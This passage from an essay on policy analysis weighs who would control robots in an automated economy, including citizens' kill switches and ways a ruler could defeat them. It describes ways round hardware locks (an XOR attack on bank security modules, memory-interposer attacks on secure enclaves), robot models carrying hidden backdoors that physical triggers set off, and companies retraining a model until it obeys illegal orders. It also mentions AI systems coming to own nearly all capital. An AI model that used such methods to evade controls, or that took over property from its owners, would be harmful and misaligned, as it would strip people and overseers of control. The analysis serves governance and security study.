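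Evading the permit requirement would be very profitable if a permit cost several times as much as the robot. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips, because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. Gears and motors come from many more suppliers, so hidden robot production would probably be harder to find than hidden chips. Binder argues that any country that allowed unrestricted robots would soon be vastly richer than the others, and that one would eventually give in to the temptation.

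Whoever issued the permits would also have great power. An official could refuse them to an opposition newspaper's printing works or a hostile region's factories, and a president could exempt the army and police on grounds of national security. Foreign inspectors of the kind Plan A relies on would notice if a country built too many robots, but they would have much less reason to object if the country stayed within its limit and its ruler controlled all the robots.

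## Does owning robots give citizens power over them?

A legal limit could keep robots scarce, but scarcity would spread power only if citizens controlled some of the robots. Most proposals for sharing the wealth from automation would give citizens much less than that control.

In the ranking by Trammell and Ho, philanthropy gives citizens the least control over capital, because robot owners choose whether to share some of their income. Capital is anything productive besides people's work, so it includes robots, factories and data centres. Under a universal basic income, the state pays everyone cash. A sovereign wealth fund, which is an investment fund owned by a state, could hold shares in the companies that own the robots. Universal basic capital gives shares or other productive assets to the citizens themselves, and the most extreme version adds kill switches.

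| Scheme | Who votes on how companies are run? | Who receives the income? | Who could stop the payments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | The robots' owners | The owners, who give some of it away | The donors |
| Universal basic income | The owners, though citizens elect the government that taxes and regulates them | The owners, and citizens through taxes | The government, or companies that move beyond its reach |
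| Sovereign wealth fund | The fund's managers, under rules the government sets | The state, which pays citizens or funds services | The government |
| Universal basic capital | Citizens, if their shares carry votes | Citizens | Company boards, by cutting dividends, or a government that seizes the shares |

A government may lose tax revenue when a company moves abroad, but a fund that owns shares in the company is still entitled to dividends. Norway uses its fund to pay for public services, while Alaska's pays residents a yearly dividend. Alaskans had come to think of that payment as theirs, but they did not own any part of the fund. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court later ruled that he could.

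Trammell and Ho point out that a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more control than millions of small shareholdings would. This advantage depends on the state staying democratic, because whoever controlled the government would control the fund's votes. A fund that owned most of a country's robots could therefore make it easier for a ruler to take command of them.

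### Why hand out capital instead of cash?

People who received a basic income could use it to buy shares or robots. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a state might still hand out capital instead of cash. People may save too little or invest badly, because they are used to living on wages and expect the state to look after them. Their choices also affect their neighbours' safety. Finally, the state may be able to acquire and manage capital more efficiently. For instance, many private companies are open only to large investors, and a government could fit machines with kill switches faster than millions of small shareholders could demand them.

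Only the effect on neighbours is an argument about power. It conflicts with the argument about cost, because the cheapest way to invest on everyone's behalf may be to put all the capital in one large fund, which would leave a few people in control.

### A share in a fleet or a robot at home

Suppose that in the country with ten million robots and ten million households, one company owns all the robots and each household owns one share. A household that objects to how the company uses them can vote against the directors at the next annual meeting, but it needs about five million others to do the same. Meanwhile, the managers could send a hundred thousand robots to help with a crackdown without asking anyone. If each household instead kept a robot at home, any household could refuse on its own.

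Behar (2026), in *Trump is driving capital out of capitalism*, writes that shareholders can elect the board, request information and raise concerns with managers. He argues that the US government is now stripping these rights away, which shows how much they depend on the state. Even if shareholders kept all of these rights, they would have no right to stop a particular machine.

Managers also know far more about a company than its investors do. The blogger Beren explains in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that managers concentrate on one business, while people with index funds own small parts of hundreds and have little reason to study any of them. He expects the problem to get worse if AI systems run companies faster than people can follow. Individual American investors already vote only about three in ten of their shares, and customers of index funds usually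 leave the voting to the fund manager.

Tesla's plans for its Optimus robots show how little influence a small shareholder's vote can have. In October 2025, Elon Musk told investors he was uncomfortable building a "robot army" unless he had strong influence over it. Two weeks later, shareholders approved a pay deal that could raise his stake to about a quarter of the company. Norway's sovereign wealth fund voted against the deal, but it owned only a little over 1% of Tesla.

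A robot at home is a weak check on a ruler for a different reason: he depends mainly on machines in mines, power stations, factories and the army. He might hardly notice if a million families stopped lending out the robots that do their laundry. People therefore have strong control over the robots they keep, at least if the maker does not control them through software, but those robots may not matter much. Shares cover machines that matter more but give people only weak control over them. Kill switches are an attempt to strengthen that control by letting a citizen stop a valuable machine remotely.

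### Is there a right to own an armed robot?

A household with an armed robot could resist as well as refuse to cooperate. The US Constitution's Second Amendment protects the right to "keep and bear Arms", and Terzian rejected the view that this covers only weapons a person can carry. In *“Gunba Control”*, Szymanski (2021), an army lawyer who taught at West Point, considered how courts might apply the right to three imaginary machines: a flying drone that guards a garden, a robot dog that acts as a bodyguard, and the "Gunba", which looks like a robot vacuum cleaner and works only inside the home. Each contains an ordinary pistol, which the owner aims and fires by phone.

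He predicted that courts would uphold bans on the drone and the dog but strike down a ban on the Gunba. In 2008 the Supreme Court had held that the right to bear arms is strongest when people defend themselves at home. Most federal appeals courts then used a two-step test. First they asked whether a law burdened the right at all, which depended partly on whether the weapon was in common use for lawful purposes or was "dangerous and unusual". If it did, they weighed the burden against the government's reasons for the law.

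The Supreme Court eliminated the second step in 2022, when it told lower courts to stop weighing interests and to ask whether a gun law fits the country's historical tradition, according to The New Republic's *The Supreme Court Is Closely Divided on AR-15 Bans*. Courts still ask whether a weapon is in common use, which is a problem for any new weapon. If a state bans armed robots before anyone buys them, they can never come into common use. Szymanski suggested that a manufacturer could avoid this by arguing that the pistol inside the robot is already common, but he warned that makers might have to get robots on sale before legislatures acted.

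The Supreme Court may soon settle part of this question. On 2 December 2026 it heard *Khaya v. Cook County*, a challenge to bans on AR-15s and similar rifles. A decision is expected by early July, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans*. Justice Neil Gorsuch worried that under a common-use test, legislatures would lose the power to ban a gun once it became popular. According to Talking Points Memo's *SCOTUS Finds Reasons Why Connecticut Can’t Ban AR-15s*, he suggested protecting any "linear descendant" of a weapon that people used for both self-defence and militia service. Lawyers defending the bans would instead exclude unusually dangerous weapons from protection. Cato Institute's *The Supreme Court’s AR-15 Cases* argues that this test could deny protection to any big advance in weapons, since the first Colt revolvers were unusually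 dangerous compared with single-shot pistols.

An armed robot might do best under Gorsuch's test, if judges saw it as a pistol that can move. An early ban would probably stand under the common-use test. Under the test that Cato criticises, a robot could lose protection because it was new and powerful.

Even a win in court might not help citizens against a ruler. Szymanski's Gunba would probably survive a legal challenge because of its safety features. Owners would have to register it with the state, it would shut down if anyone took it out of the house, and its maker would keep the video whenever it fired. The maker could also disable it during a police raid, which Szymanski suggests to protect officers. If a government could have every Gunba switched off before its police arrived, it would have little to fear from the robots.

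### The danger to other people

Trammell and Ho's comparison with the American Founders relies on the assumption that armed citizens make their neighbours safer, but armed robots could also make them less safe. Szymanski notes that an owner could commit a crime from far away, and that a thief could pick up a drone after its battery died. People walking past a robot dog could not tell whether it was about to shoot. He cites a finding that between 2015 and 2018 at least 47 Americans shot friends, relatives, housemates or emergency workers whom they had mistaken for intruders. Those people used ordinary guns, but owners watching through a robot's video feed might make the same mistake.

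Governments have already restricted flying robots. A 2018 federal law bans arming a drone without permission, with fines of up to $25,000. Popular Science's *Fear Not The Drone Apocalypse* reports that Connecticut moved to outlaw armed drones after a teenager attached a gun, and later a flamethrower, to one.

One hacker might take over all the armed household robots that ran the same software, which could not happen with rifles kept at home. Forethought feared the same weakness in robot armies.

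In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel consider a more general version of armed resistance. They argue that people can have "real power" either because production needs them or because they can destroy things. Once production no longer needs people, citizens might still be able to do enough damage to demand a say in government, though Trammell and Patel hope not enough to bring down the world. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected in a comment on the essay that biological weapons mostly threaten people, so they would become less of a threat to a state as machines took over its work. He added that if they did threaten the state, it would have a reason to keep its population small and confined.

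Kulveit's objection is strong against weapons of mass destruction but weaker against a right to switch off one's own robot, because losing some of his workforce would give a ruler less reason to see the whole population as a danger.

### Wealth when machines do all the work

Trammell and Patel are mainly concerned with what happens to ownership once machines can do all the work. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to become more unequal because rich people save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because an extra hammer is worth little without someone to use it. As the rich built up more capital, each unit earned less and wages rose. Robots that need no workers would stay useful however many there were, so this correction would disappear and nearly all income would go to the robots' owners.

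Inequality would then depend on who owned capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa. But rich and poor Americans own different assets. The richest tenth own 93% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. Housing makes up about half of the poorer group's wealth, and cheap houses would be of little use to an automated economy.

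Universal basic capital could give everyone an equal start, but people who saved more would still pull ahead. If capital earns a return *r* each year, and two people with equal holdings reinvest shares *s*₁ and *s*₂ of what they earn, then after *t* years the first has

((1 + *s*₁*r*) / (1 + *s*₂*r*))ᵗ

times as much as the second. Suppose one reinvests 90% and the other 60%. At a return of 5%, the saver has about twice as much after 50 years. At 30%, which is more like what a fast-growing automated economy might offer, the saver has about 40 times as much. Nobody has to cheat or make a bad investment for this to happen.

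Returns would probably differ too, because some of the fastest-growing companies are private and most small investors can't invest in them. The share of US corporate capital in private companies rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% recently.

Trammell and Patel recommend a steep tax on large holdings of capital, extra taxes on big inheritances, and perhaps a grant for every newborn. They want the state to hand out capital as well as income because they think the main reason to keep private property in such an economy is to spread power. Without that benefit, the state might as well own everything and share the proceeds.

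The tax would be hard to collect. If one of two countries raises its rate, an investor can put all new money into the other. At a return of 5%, the low-tax country would have twice as much of that investor's capital as the other after around a decade, but at 100% this would happen within a year. So Trammell and Patel think the tax would need an international agreement, and they are not optimistic about getting one.

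### Would owners keep their property?

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied within days that this conclusion follows from its assumptions but that they are unlikely to hold. Trammell and Patel assume that people will still own most capital and that courts will enforce their claims, however large. Mowshowitz thinks AI systems would be the best investors and would end up with nearly all property if the law let them own it, but would have trouble doing business if it did not.

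He is not troubled by inequality itself, and would happily let others own galaxies if he were a thousand times richer. But he accepts that enough wealth turns into power. He expects a democracy to redistribute heavily if voters stay in control. He doubts that they will stay in control once they have neither economic nor military strength, and anything they receive after that is charity.

Trammell and Patel, by contrast, expect redistribution to become easier while democracy lasts, because the economy will no longer need high rewards to get people to work hard. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether democracy would last. Ownership on paper does little to settle that, because citizens rely on the state to enforce their right to the property they are supposed to use to restrain it.

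Physical possession partly avoids this circle. A government can cancel shares by changing a register, but it has to go and collect things that people keep at home. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt ordered Americans to hand in most of their gold coins and bullion at $20.67 an ounce, and the government raised the price to $35 the next year. Many people kept their coins anyway. A robot that connects to a network would be much easier to find than a coin in a drawer, and a ruler who badly needed robots would try harder to collect them.

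### What happened to the landowners

Beren compares people who own capital today with Europe's landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Although the aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of the capital, and industry needed a great deal of investment, they were a minor force at best within one or two centuries. Beren worries that AI systems will replace human owners in the same way, but the comparison also applies to citizens who own robots while a ruler or a company owns something newer.

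Part of his explanation is that the valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories and railways. Landlords knew what a farm could yield and set the rent to take most of it. They could not judge what a factory would earn on the same site, so factory owners kept much of the profit. New firms also grew by reinvesting their earnings, which gave outsiders few chances to buy in. Household humanoids could similarly lose their importance if factories came to rely on quite different machines.

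Beren adds that the original owners are bound to be diluted unless they capture all the growth. Suppose that each time the economy doubles, existing owners get a fraction *c* of the new capital, in proportion to what they already have, and newcomers get the rest. Each doubling multiplies the original owners' share by (1 + *c*)/2. If *c* is 0.99, they keep 97% of their initial share after seven doublings. If *c* is 0.5, which Beren thinks is closer to the truth or even too high, they keep 13%. The economy would be 128 times as large by then, so they would be about 17 times richer but would have lost most of their influence.

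Beren gives no data for his history, and it fits Britain only loosely. Landowners were still the country's richest group in the 1870s, a century after the first large cotton mills. Cheap American grain then reduced their rents, Parliament introduced a new tax on estates in 1894, and in 1911 it took away most of the House of Lords' power to block laws. Industry weakened the aristocrats, but voters and elected politicians removed much of the power they had left.

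Readers of the LessWrong copy of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* raised other doubts. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, though another replied that most noble families had dropped out of the landowning class. Some aristocrats became industrialists. Another reader argued that people could keep most of their capital if they had AI systems that served them faithfully. The reader compared this to a large share of the early factory owners working for the aristocracy. This is a good answer to the fear that AI systems will take over from their owners, but it would help ordinary citizens against a ruler only if their AI were about as good as his.

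### Shares that cannot be sold

People can also lose their capital by selling it. In 1992 Russia began giving nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply or put them into funds that collapsed, and managers bought up their workers' shares. A few businessmen controlled much of Russian industry by the end of the decade, though they got some of the best companies through rigged auctions rather than from the public.

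One reply is to ban the sale of shares. Trammell and Ho note that Americans already cannot borrow against their future social security payments, and a state could restrict shares in a similar way. Common Dreams (2019) published a proposal for company shares that, like votes, nobody can buy or sell. Each new employee would get one share and one vote on everything from management to bonuses. This would spread control widely in a company with many workers, but a company run by robots would have hardly any shareholders.

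Congress tried something close to this in Alaska, with citizens who were not employees. In 1971 it settled the land claims of Alaska Natives partly by creating corporations and giving each person shares, usually 100, which they could not sell for 20 years. It later extended the ban until a corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. The rule has kept outsiders from buying the corporations and their land. But children born after the law passed got no shares unless they inherited some or a corporation issued more.

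A country that gave out robots or shares only once would have the same problem with every new generation, and a ban on sales would not stop newer companies from outgrowing the old ones. The Common Dreams proposal would also give every baby a trust fund, which the central bank would top up from time to time. Whoever set the size of those payments could cut them, as Alaska's governor did in 2016.

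## How would a citizens' veto over machines work?

Citizens could hold kill switches separately or together. Trammell and Ho describe a version in which each citizen has a switch for particular equipment. In a proposal posted online in 2026, citizens would share a single switch, and all the machines would stop once enough people withdrew consent. Neither proposal explains the engineering in much detail, but researchers have worked out much of it for controlling the chips that run AI.

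### One switch for each citizen

Trammell and Ho's switch would let the owner direct the equipment or even destroy it, as well as shut it down. They don't specify the device, but it could resemble what Garfinkel (2021), in *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*, calls smart property:

1. The owner has a private key, a secret number used to sign messages. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody can forge it.
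2. A shared record that no single party controls lists the machine next to its owner's public key.
3. The machine reads this record and obeys only commands signed by its owner.
4. To give the machine away, the owner signs an entry naming someone else, and from then on the machine obeys the new owner.

Garfinkel gives the example of a car that starts only for its owner, and a citizen could stop a distant turbine in the same way. The result is proportional withdrawal, in which each citizen who refuses stops only the machines he or she controls. Garfinkel notes that a designer could also include a government key that can always shut down the car or transfer it to someone else. Courts could use this key to recover stolen machines, but a ruler who held it could take every citizen's machine at once.

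The powers to direct, stop and destroy machines each have a problem. If citizens could direct the machines, so could anyone who stole their keys. Stopping a machine is safer, but a ruler who needs it can try to force the owner to restart it. Destroying it removes the reason to coerce the owner. France reportedly did something similar in April 1961, when it exploded a nuclear device in the Algerian desert so that the officers rebelling against de Gaulle could not seize it. But citizens would be reluctant to destroy their own property, and Trammell and Ho warn that building self-destruct devices into critical infrastructure could be immensely risky.

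### One switch for everybody

The 2026 proposal would put a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that guards keys, into every automated asset. It would work as follows:

1. Every person holds a digital share, and their consent is on by default.
2. Anyone can revoke consent at any time.
3. A special body counts the remaining consents and compares them with a threshold, for example 75% of the population.
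4. While consent stays at or above the threshold, the modules keep receiving fresh authorisation.
5. If it falls below, the authorisations stop and so do the machines.

This is a threshold veto, under which all the machines stop once a set share of citizens withdraws consent.

Because consent is on by default, people who pay no attention count as agreeing. If they had to renew it every month, anyone who forgot would count as refusing. In a country of 100 million adults where 20 million forgot, just over 5 million deliberate refusals would be enough to stop everything.

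The proposal gives a share to every person on Earth, which would make it useless against most tyrants. No country has a quarter of the world's people, so the machines would keep running even if everyone in India or China revoked consent. To restrain a national ruler, the system would have to count only the people of that country.

### How a machine waits for permission

A ruler could shield a machine from radio signals so that an order to stop never reached it. The machine therefore has to stop by itself unless it keeps getting permission to run. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, designed a lock of this kind for AI chips. It consists of thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each of which performs some essential task, such as routing data. Each block goes through the same steps:

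1. It generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner.
2. An authoriser signs the number with a private key and sends back the result, which serves as a licence.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer built permanently into the circuit.
4. If the signature is genuine, the block adds to its allowance of operations. The allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on and falls by one with each operation.
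5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its task and the chip no longer works properly.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these blocks would take up about 0.5% of a large AI chip. The paper leaves open who should authorise the chips, but mentions regulators or countries that have signed an agreement. In a citizens' veto, the body that counts consent would authorise them.

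Choosing how long a licence should last is hard. Petrie suggests days, so that someone can fix a broken network connection before the chips stop. But a ruler whose citizens had revoked consent could also keep using the robots for those few days. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 lasted only three days, so robots with week-long licences could have worked for the plotters throughout. Designers would also need to cap the total permission a chip can hold, or a ruler could save up months of it before acting.

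### How many people would have to refuse?

Suppose a country has 100 million adults and 80 million robots, the American cap in *AI 2040*, and control over the robots is spread evenly among the adults. With a 75% threshold, just over 25 million people could stop all the robots by revoking consent. Under proportional withdrawal, if 5% of the holders refused, they would stop about 4 million robots, and the other 76 million would keep working.

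Proportional withdrawal does better when a ruler needs nearly all the robots, and much worse when he needs only a few. If he needs *R* robots out of *N*, the share of holders who must refuse is more than

1 − *R*/*N*

| Robots the ruler needs | Share who must refuse under proportional withdrawal | Share who must refuse under a 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 76 million | more than 5% | more than 25% |
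| 60 million | more than 25% | more than 25% |
| 40 million | more than 50% | more than 25% |
| 8 million | more than 90% | more than 25% |
| 2 million | more than 97.5% | more than 25% |

The last row could describe a ruler who only wants to police the country. He would need one holder in forty to cooperate, and he could choose his strongest supporters. That share is not much larger than the share of people the great powers had in their armies for most of the past four centuries. A veto is therefore strong only where a ruler needs most of the machines or where the rule stops all of them.

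This calculation treats all robots as interchangeable, which they are not. Police robots need electricity and spare parts, so the people with switches for power stations could stop far more than their own share of robots. A state that wanted proportional withdrawal to work could put the switches on equipment that the police robots depend on. The ruler's obvious response would be to give his police robots their own generators and a stockpile of parts.

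Even a quarter of all adults is a lot of people to persuade. In Chenoweth's data, the average campaign since 2010 drew 1.3% of the population at its peak. Revoking consent on a phone is much easier than facing riot police, so turnout could be far higher. But unlike a demonstration, a veto would shut down the machines that produce the protesters' own food and electricity. A ruler might exploit this by taking power in small steps, none of them bad enough for people to accept a shutdown.

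### Who counts the refusals?

In the 2026 proposal, the body that counts consent is an obvious target. A ruler who captured it could keep authorising the machines regardless of what the citizens wanted.

Cryptographers have ways to avoid relying on a single counter. Secret sharing splits the signing key into pieces that reveal nothing individually but recreate the key when enough are combined. Secure multiparty computation lets several organisations calculate a total without any of them seeing the individual entries. Garfinkel reports that Denmark used it in 2008 for a sugar beet auction with more than a thousand bidders, and that researchers have long discussed using it for elections. With a trustworthy public log, outsiders can also check that the organisations calculated the total correctly.

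The organisations could still collude. A country could reduce this risk by choosing ones that distrust each other, such as rival parties, a trade union and a foreign university. However, a ruler might be able to threaten all the domestic ones.

A small election in 2025 showed the opposite danger. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) describes how the International Association for Cryptologic Research gave each of three trustees one part of the key needed to read the votes. It required all three parts so that no two trustees could rig the result. One trustee lost his part, so nobody could ever read the result. The association had to rerun the election, this time requiring only two of the three parts.

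The same trade-off applies to any key split into *n* parts of which *k* are needed. Any *k* holders can together forge consent, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block it. If a country required seven of nine parts, a ruler would have to control seven holders to keep the machines running against the citizens' will, but an enemy could stop the machines by killing or bribing three. The cryptographers' lost key only forced them to vote again, but losing the keys to a country's machines could stop its whole economy. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips.

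### Threats, bribes and false identities

Proportional withdrawal exposes the people who use it. When a robot stops, whoever has it can look up its owner and send the police. The first people to refuse would take the greatest risk for the least effect.

A threshold veto can be secret, like a ballot, because only the total matters. Officials could still go door to door and make people show them their phones. Estonia addresses this problem in online elections by letting anyone who voted under pressure vote again later. Citizens with a permanent veto could likewise revoke consent after the officials had left, although the officials might come back. People who depend on the government for their income are also easy to threaten, so the 2026 proposal would have several independent bodies make the payments.

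A ruler could also try bribery. Suppose 30 million of the 100 million adults want to revoke consent. The ruler has to win back only 5 million of them, which at $1,000 each would cost $5 billion, an amount a rich country could easily afford. Many people might accept, because one person's consent is very unlikely to decide anything. Secrecy also helps prevent bribery, since a ruler won't pay much for consent that people can secretly withdraw the next day.

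If bribery failed, the ruler could change the list of citizens. Consent in this example stands at 70%. To raise it to 75%, he would need to add 20 million invented people who all consent:

(70 + 20) / (100 + 20) = 75%

It would be much easier to remove real people. Striking about 6.7 million of the refusers off the list would have the same effect:

70 / (100 − 6.7) ≈ 75%

With a secret count, a ruler would not know exactly whom to remove from the list, but he could pick regions that had voted against him. The best protection is probably to let rival parties inspect the list and let courts hear complaints, as many countries already do with electoral rolls. A country could also forbid removals during a dispute. But these protections need independent courts and a real opposition, so they would do little to stop a ruler who has already got rid of both.

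### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States has decades of experience locking dangerous machines. Around 1960, members of Congress visited NATO bases where allied pilots sat in aircraft loaded with American nuclear weapons. At some bases, the only American control over the weapons was a young sentry with a rifle. The government responded with permissive action links, locks that keep a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. Some early versions were combination locks whose code could be split between two people.

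The first electrical locks on weapons were easy to wire around, so designers buried later ones deep inside the weapon. In the most advanced versions, too many wrong codes or an attempt to get past the lock would disable the weapon until it went back to the factory. These designs are encouraging for anyone who wants to build a lock that its holder cannot remove.

But these locks have the opposite political purpose from a citizens' veto. They have strengthened the person at the top by making it harder for everyone below to act alone. According to War on the Rocks, American nuclear controls concentrate on preventing unauthorised use before the president gives an order. Similarly, two-person rules require two officers to act together to launch a missile, but the president can order the launch without anyone else's agreement.

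The armed forces also resisted the locks for years. In 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members, the US defence secretary learned that many of the tactical weapons stationed abroad still had no locks. The Navy kept its weapons at sea exempt for much longer, partly because sending codes to submarines is difficult.

According to a well-known story, the Air Force set the launch code for its land-based missiles to eight zeros to avoid delays. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, pointed out that this account confuses the locks in warheads with separate "use control systems", and the Air Force has denied the story. Still, people who think a lock puts them in danger have a motive to weaken it, and so would generals who had to ask citizens for permission to use their robots.

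### Breaking the lock

Banks have used security modules since the 1980s, mainly to stop their own staff from stealing customers' PINs. Anderson's *Advanced Cryptographic Engineering* (2020), a security textbook chapter, describes how two people in a branch, such as the manager and the accountant, each entered part of a cash machine's key. The security module combined the parts using exclusive-or, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a zero wherever they match.

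An attacker could therefore combine a part with itself and get a key made entirely of zeros. Another command encrypted one key with another, so the attacker could use it to get the bank's most valuable key encrypted with the zero key. The attacker could easily decrypt that key and then work out the PIN for any account. The software let one person get around a sensible rule requiring two, and the flaw went unnoticed for years.

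Anderson reports that someone has found an attack on at least one version of every security module on the market. He blames this mainly on the makers, who keep adding features until one creates a flaw. A module that only checked signatures and counted down an allowance would give an attacker far fewer features to exploit.

A citizens' veto would still have to work when the people it was meant to restrain had physical control of the robots. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes an attack on secure enclaves, areas of a processor meant to protect data even from the computer's owner. The attacker must control the operating system and insert a small device between a memory chip and its socket. The attack takes about three minutes and defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The researchers who built the device spent less than $1,000. A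 ruler would have far more money and could work on the robots for months.

Petrie's design is meant to make this kind of attacker more likely to fail. The chip would have thousands of separate locks, and an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits beside them. The main version also stores no secret on the chip for an attacker to steal. But nobody has yet built a chip like this, and Petrie mainly wants to stop a well-funded private group. A government that has the chips, and perhaps helped to make them, would be harder to stop. Existing hardware would be even less secure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a firmware update might add operating licences to current AI chips, but it is unclear whether those chips can protect a private key from someone who has physical access to them.

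A ruler's engineers could also replace a robot's locked circuit board with an unlocked one, because a motor will turn for any controller that sends it the right signals. Petrie's lock avoids this problem because it is part of the chip, which very few companies can make. Designers could put the lock in the chips that run the robot's AI model, but simpler machines such as armed drones can use cheap chips that are easy to replace.

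### Military exemptions and unlocked machines

A ruler might not need to break the lock that enforces a citizens' veto if the army's robots were built without one. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, observes in *d/acc* (2025) that any AI safety rule a government passes will exempt its own military by default. He suggests fitting industrial AI hardware with a chip that needs three signatures every week to keep the hardware running, all from major international bodies and at least one from a body with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so there would be no practical way to authorize one without authorizing them all.

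Petrie's method gives each request its own licence. This is more flexible, but it would let officials renew the army's licences while refusing those of a hostile city. Buterin's version is therefore safer for a citizens' veto, as long as the devices can reliably tell this week's signatures from last week's.

Governments have a serious objection to letting citizens veto military robots. An invader would try to frighten or trick citizens into switching off their own army. One compromise is to exempt a fixed number of military robots, well below the number needed to police the country. An unlimited exemption would leave citizens unable to stop the robots they had most reason to fear. In the example above, the limit might be 500,000, and inspectors would have to count the exempt robots regularly.

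Some machines would also escape the rule. Buterin aims to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, which does not require reaching every chip. A veto over robots would have to be more complete. Stopping 90% of 80 million robots would leave a ruler with 8 million, four times as many as he needs to police the country in the example.

Random inspections would help. If 2 million of the 80 million robots had no lock, each inspection would have a 2.5% chance of finding one, and the chance of finding at least one in 200 inspections would be

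1 − 0.975²⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

This works only if the inspectors can choose from all the robots. They would miss robots hidden in a closed military base and drones that small workshops had assembled from ordinary parts.

### When the wrong people pull the switch

A threshold veto strong enough to restrain a ruler also gives a large minority great power over everyone else. With a 75% threshold, 26% of the population could shut down hospitals and food deliveries until the rest gave in to its demands, but a persecuted group of 20% could not stop anything. Lowering the number of refusals needed would help the persecuted group but make blackmail easier.

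Poland's old parliament shows the danger of a veto that is too easy to use. From 1652, a single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign powers bribed deputies to use this veto, and only one session passed any laws during the thirty-year reign of Augustus III. Poland abolished the veto in 1791, but its neighbours had divided up the whole country by 1795. An enemy would need to influence far more people to trigger a citizens' veto that requires a quarter of all adults, although fake accounts and stolen keys might reduce the number.

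Exempting essential services would protect patients, and it has a precedent in the many countries that require hospital staff to provide emergency care during strikes. But somebody has to decide which services are essential, and a ruler would surely include the police. It would be safer to list the exemptions in a constitution and limit them to machines that cannot easily be used for anything else, such as ventilators and water pumps.

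Machines could also slow down instead of stopping. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes AI chips that run at reduced capacity after their licence expires. A food factory at half speed might feed people for weeks while a dispute continued. Machines that can be used against people would have to stop completely, because a robot guard could still guard a prison at half speed.

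An enemy could try to cause a shutdown without persuading anyone, by destroying the signing keys or cutting the connection to the machines. If machines were designed to keep running when they lost contact, a ruler would cut the connection himself to escape the veto. If they are designed to stop, they need licences that last longer than an ordinary failure and a backup way to receive new ones. Petrie suggests satellite links or carrying the licences by hand on storage devices.

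Restarting the machines could be harder than stopping them. The allowance in Petrie's design returns to zero whenever a chip loses power, so every machine would need a new licence after a national blackout. If power stations also needed licences to restart, the authorising body would need its own electricity to send them. A country that adopted such a veto would have to keep some generators that people could start by hand.

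## Who controls a robot whose software is copied or run in the cloud?

A kill switch lets a citizen stop a robot, but software determines what the robot does the rest of the time. Suppose every robot in the country with ten million households and ten million robots runs one company's model. A ruler planning a crackdown could order the company to send out an update, or bribe the few engineers able to do it, instead of persuading a hundred thousand households to lend their robots. If the robots also relied on the company's servers, he could have the company cut off the robots of any household that opposed him.

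Owners could still pull out their robots' batteries if they noticed in time. But an update that arrived overnight might send the robots out of the house before anyone woke up.

### One model in a million robots

Each soldier decides separately whether to obey an order. If a ruler gives an illegal order to 100,000 soldiers, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, about 10,000 will refuse, and the number will almost certainly be between 9,700 and 10,300. If he instead gives the order to 100,000 robots that run the same model, and there is a 10% chance that the model refuses, there is a 90% chance that every robot obeys and a 10% chance that every robot refuses.

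The average number of refusals is the same in both cases, but the spread around it is very different. The standard deviation is

√(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*))

where *n* is the number of soldiers or robots, *p* is the chance that each refuses, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two decisions. If *ρ* is 0, the standard deviation is about 95. If it is 1, so that all of them always do the same thing, it is 30,000. Real soldiers are somewhere in between, because they watch one another and follow the same officers. Even a correlation of 0.01 would raise the figure to about 3,000.

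Robots running the same model would not behave identically, since their cameras show them different things and many AI models choose partly at random. But a company can test an order on its model beforehand and retrain the model until it obeys, which no general can do with conscripts.

A shared model could also refuse more reliably than people do. In the German police battalion, few men took their commander's offer to be excused. If a developer trained a model never to shoot civilians, and the training worked, every robot that ran it would refuse. That protection would depend on the developer and on anyone who could change the model later.

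Owners might not be able to tell that someone had changed a robot's software. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robot security, describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a corrupted component. The robot worked normally until it encountered a particular physical trigger, so ordinary performance tests would have missed the problem. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) warns that a robot's model can inherit a hidden weakness from the language model underneath it, so a robot maker could pass it on without knowing. These planted faults are much simpler than the secret loyalties that Forethought fears, which would have to work in situations their author had not foreseen.

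Companies use shared software because it lets them improve many robots at once. According to Sacra's *Figure's Deployment Data Flywheel*, the American humanoid maker Figure can use failures at one site to improve its model, then send the improvement to its whole fleet. A soldier's experience spreads to other soldiers much more slowly.

### A fleet that stopped in Wuhan

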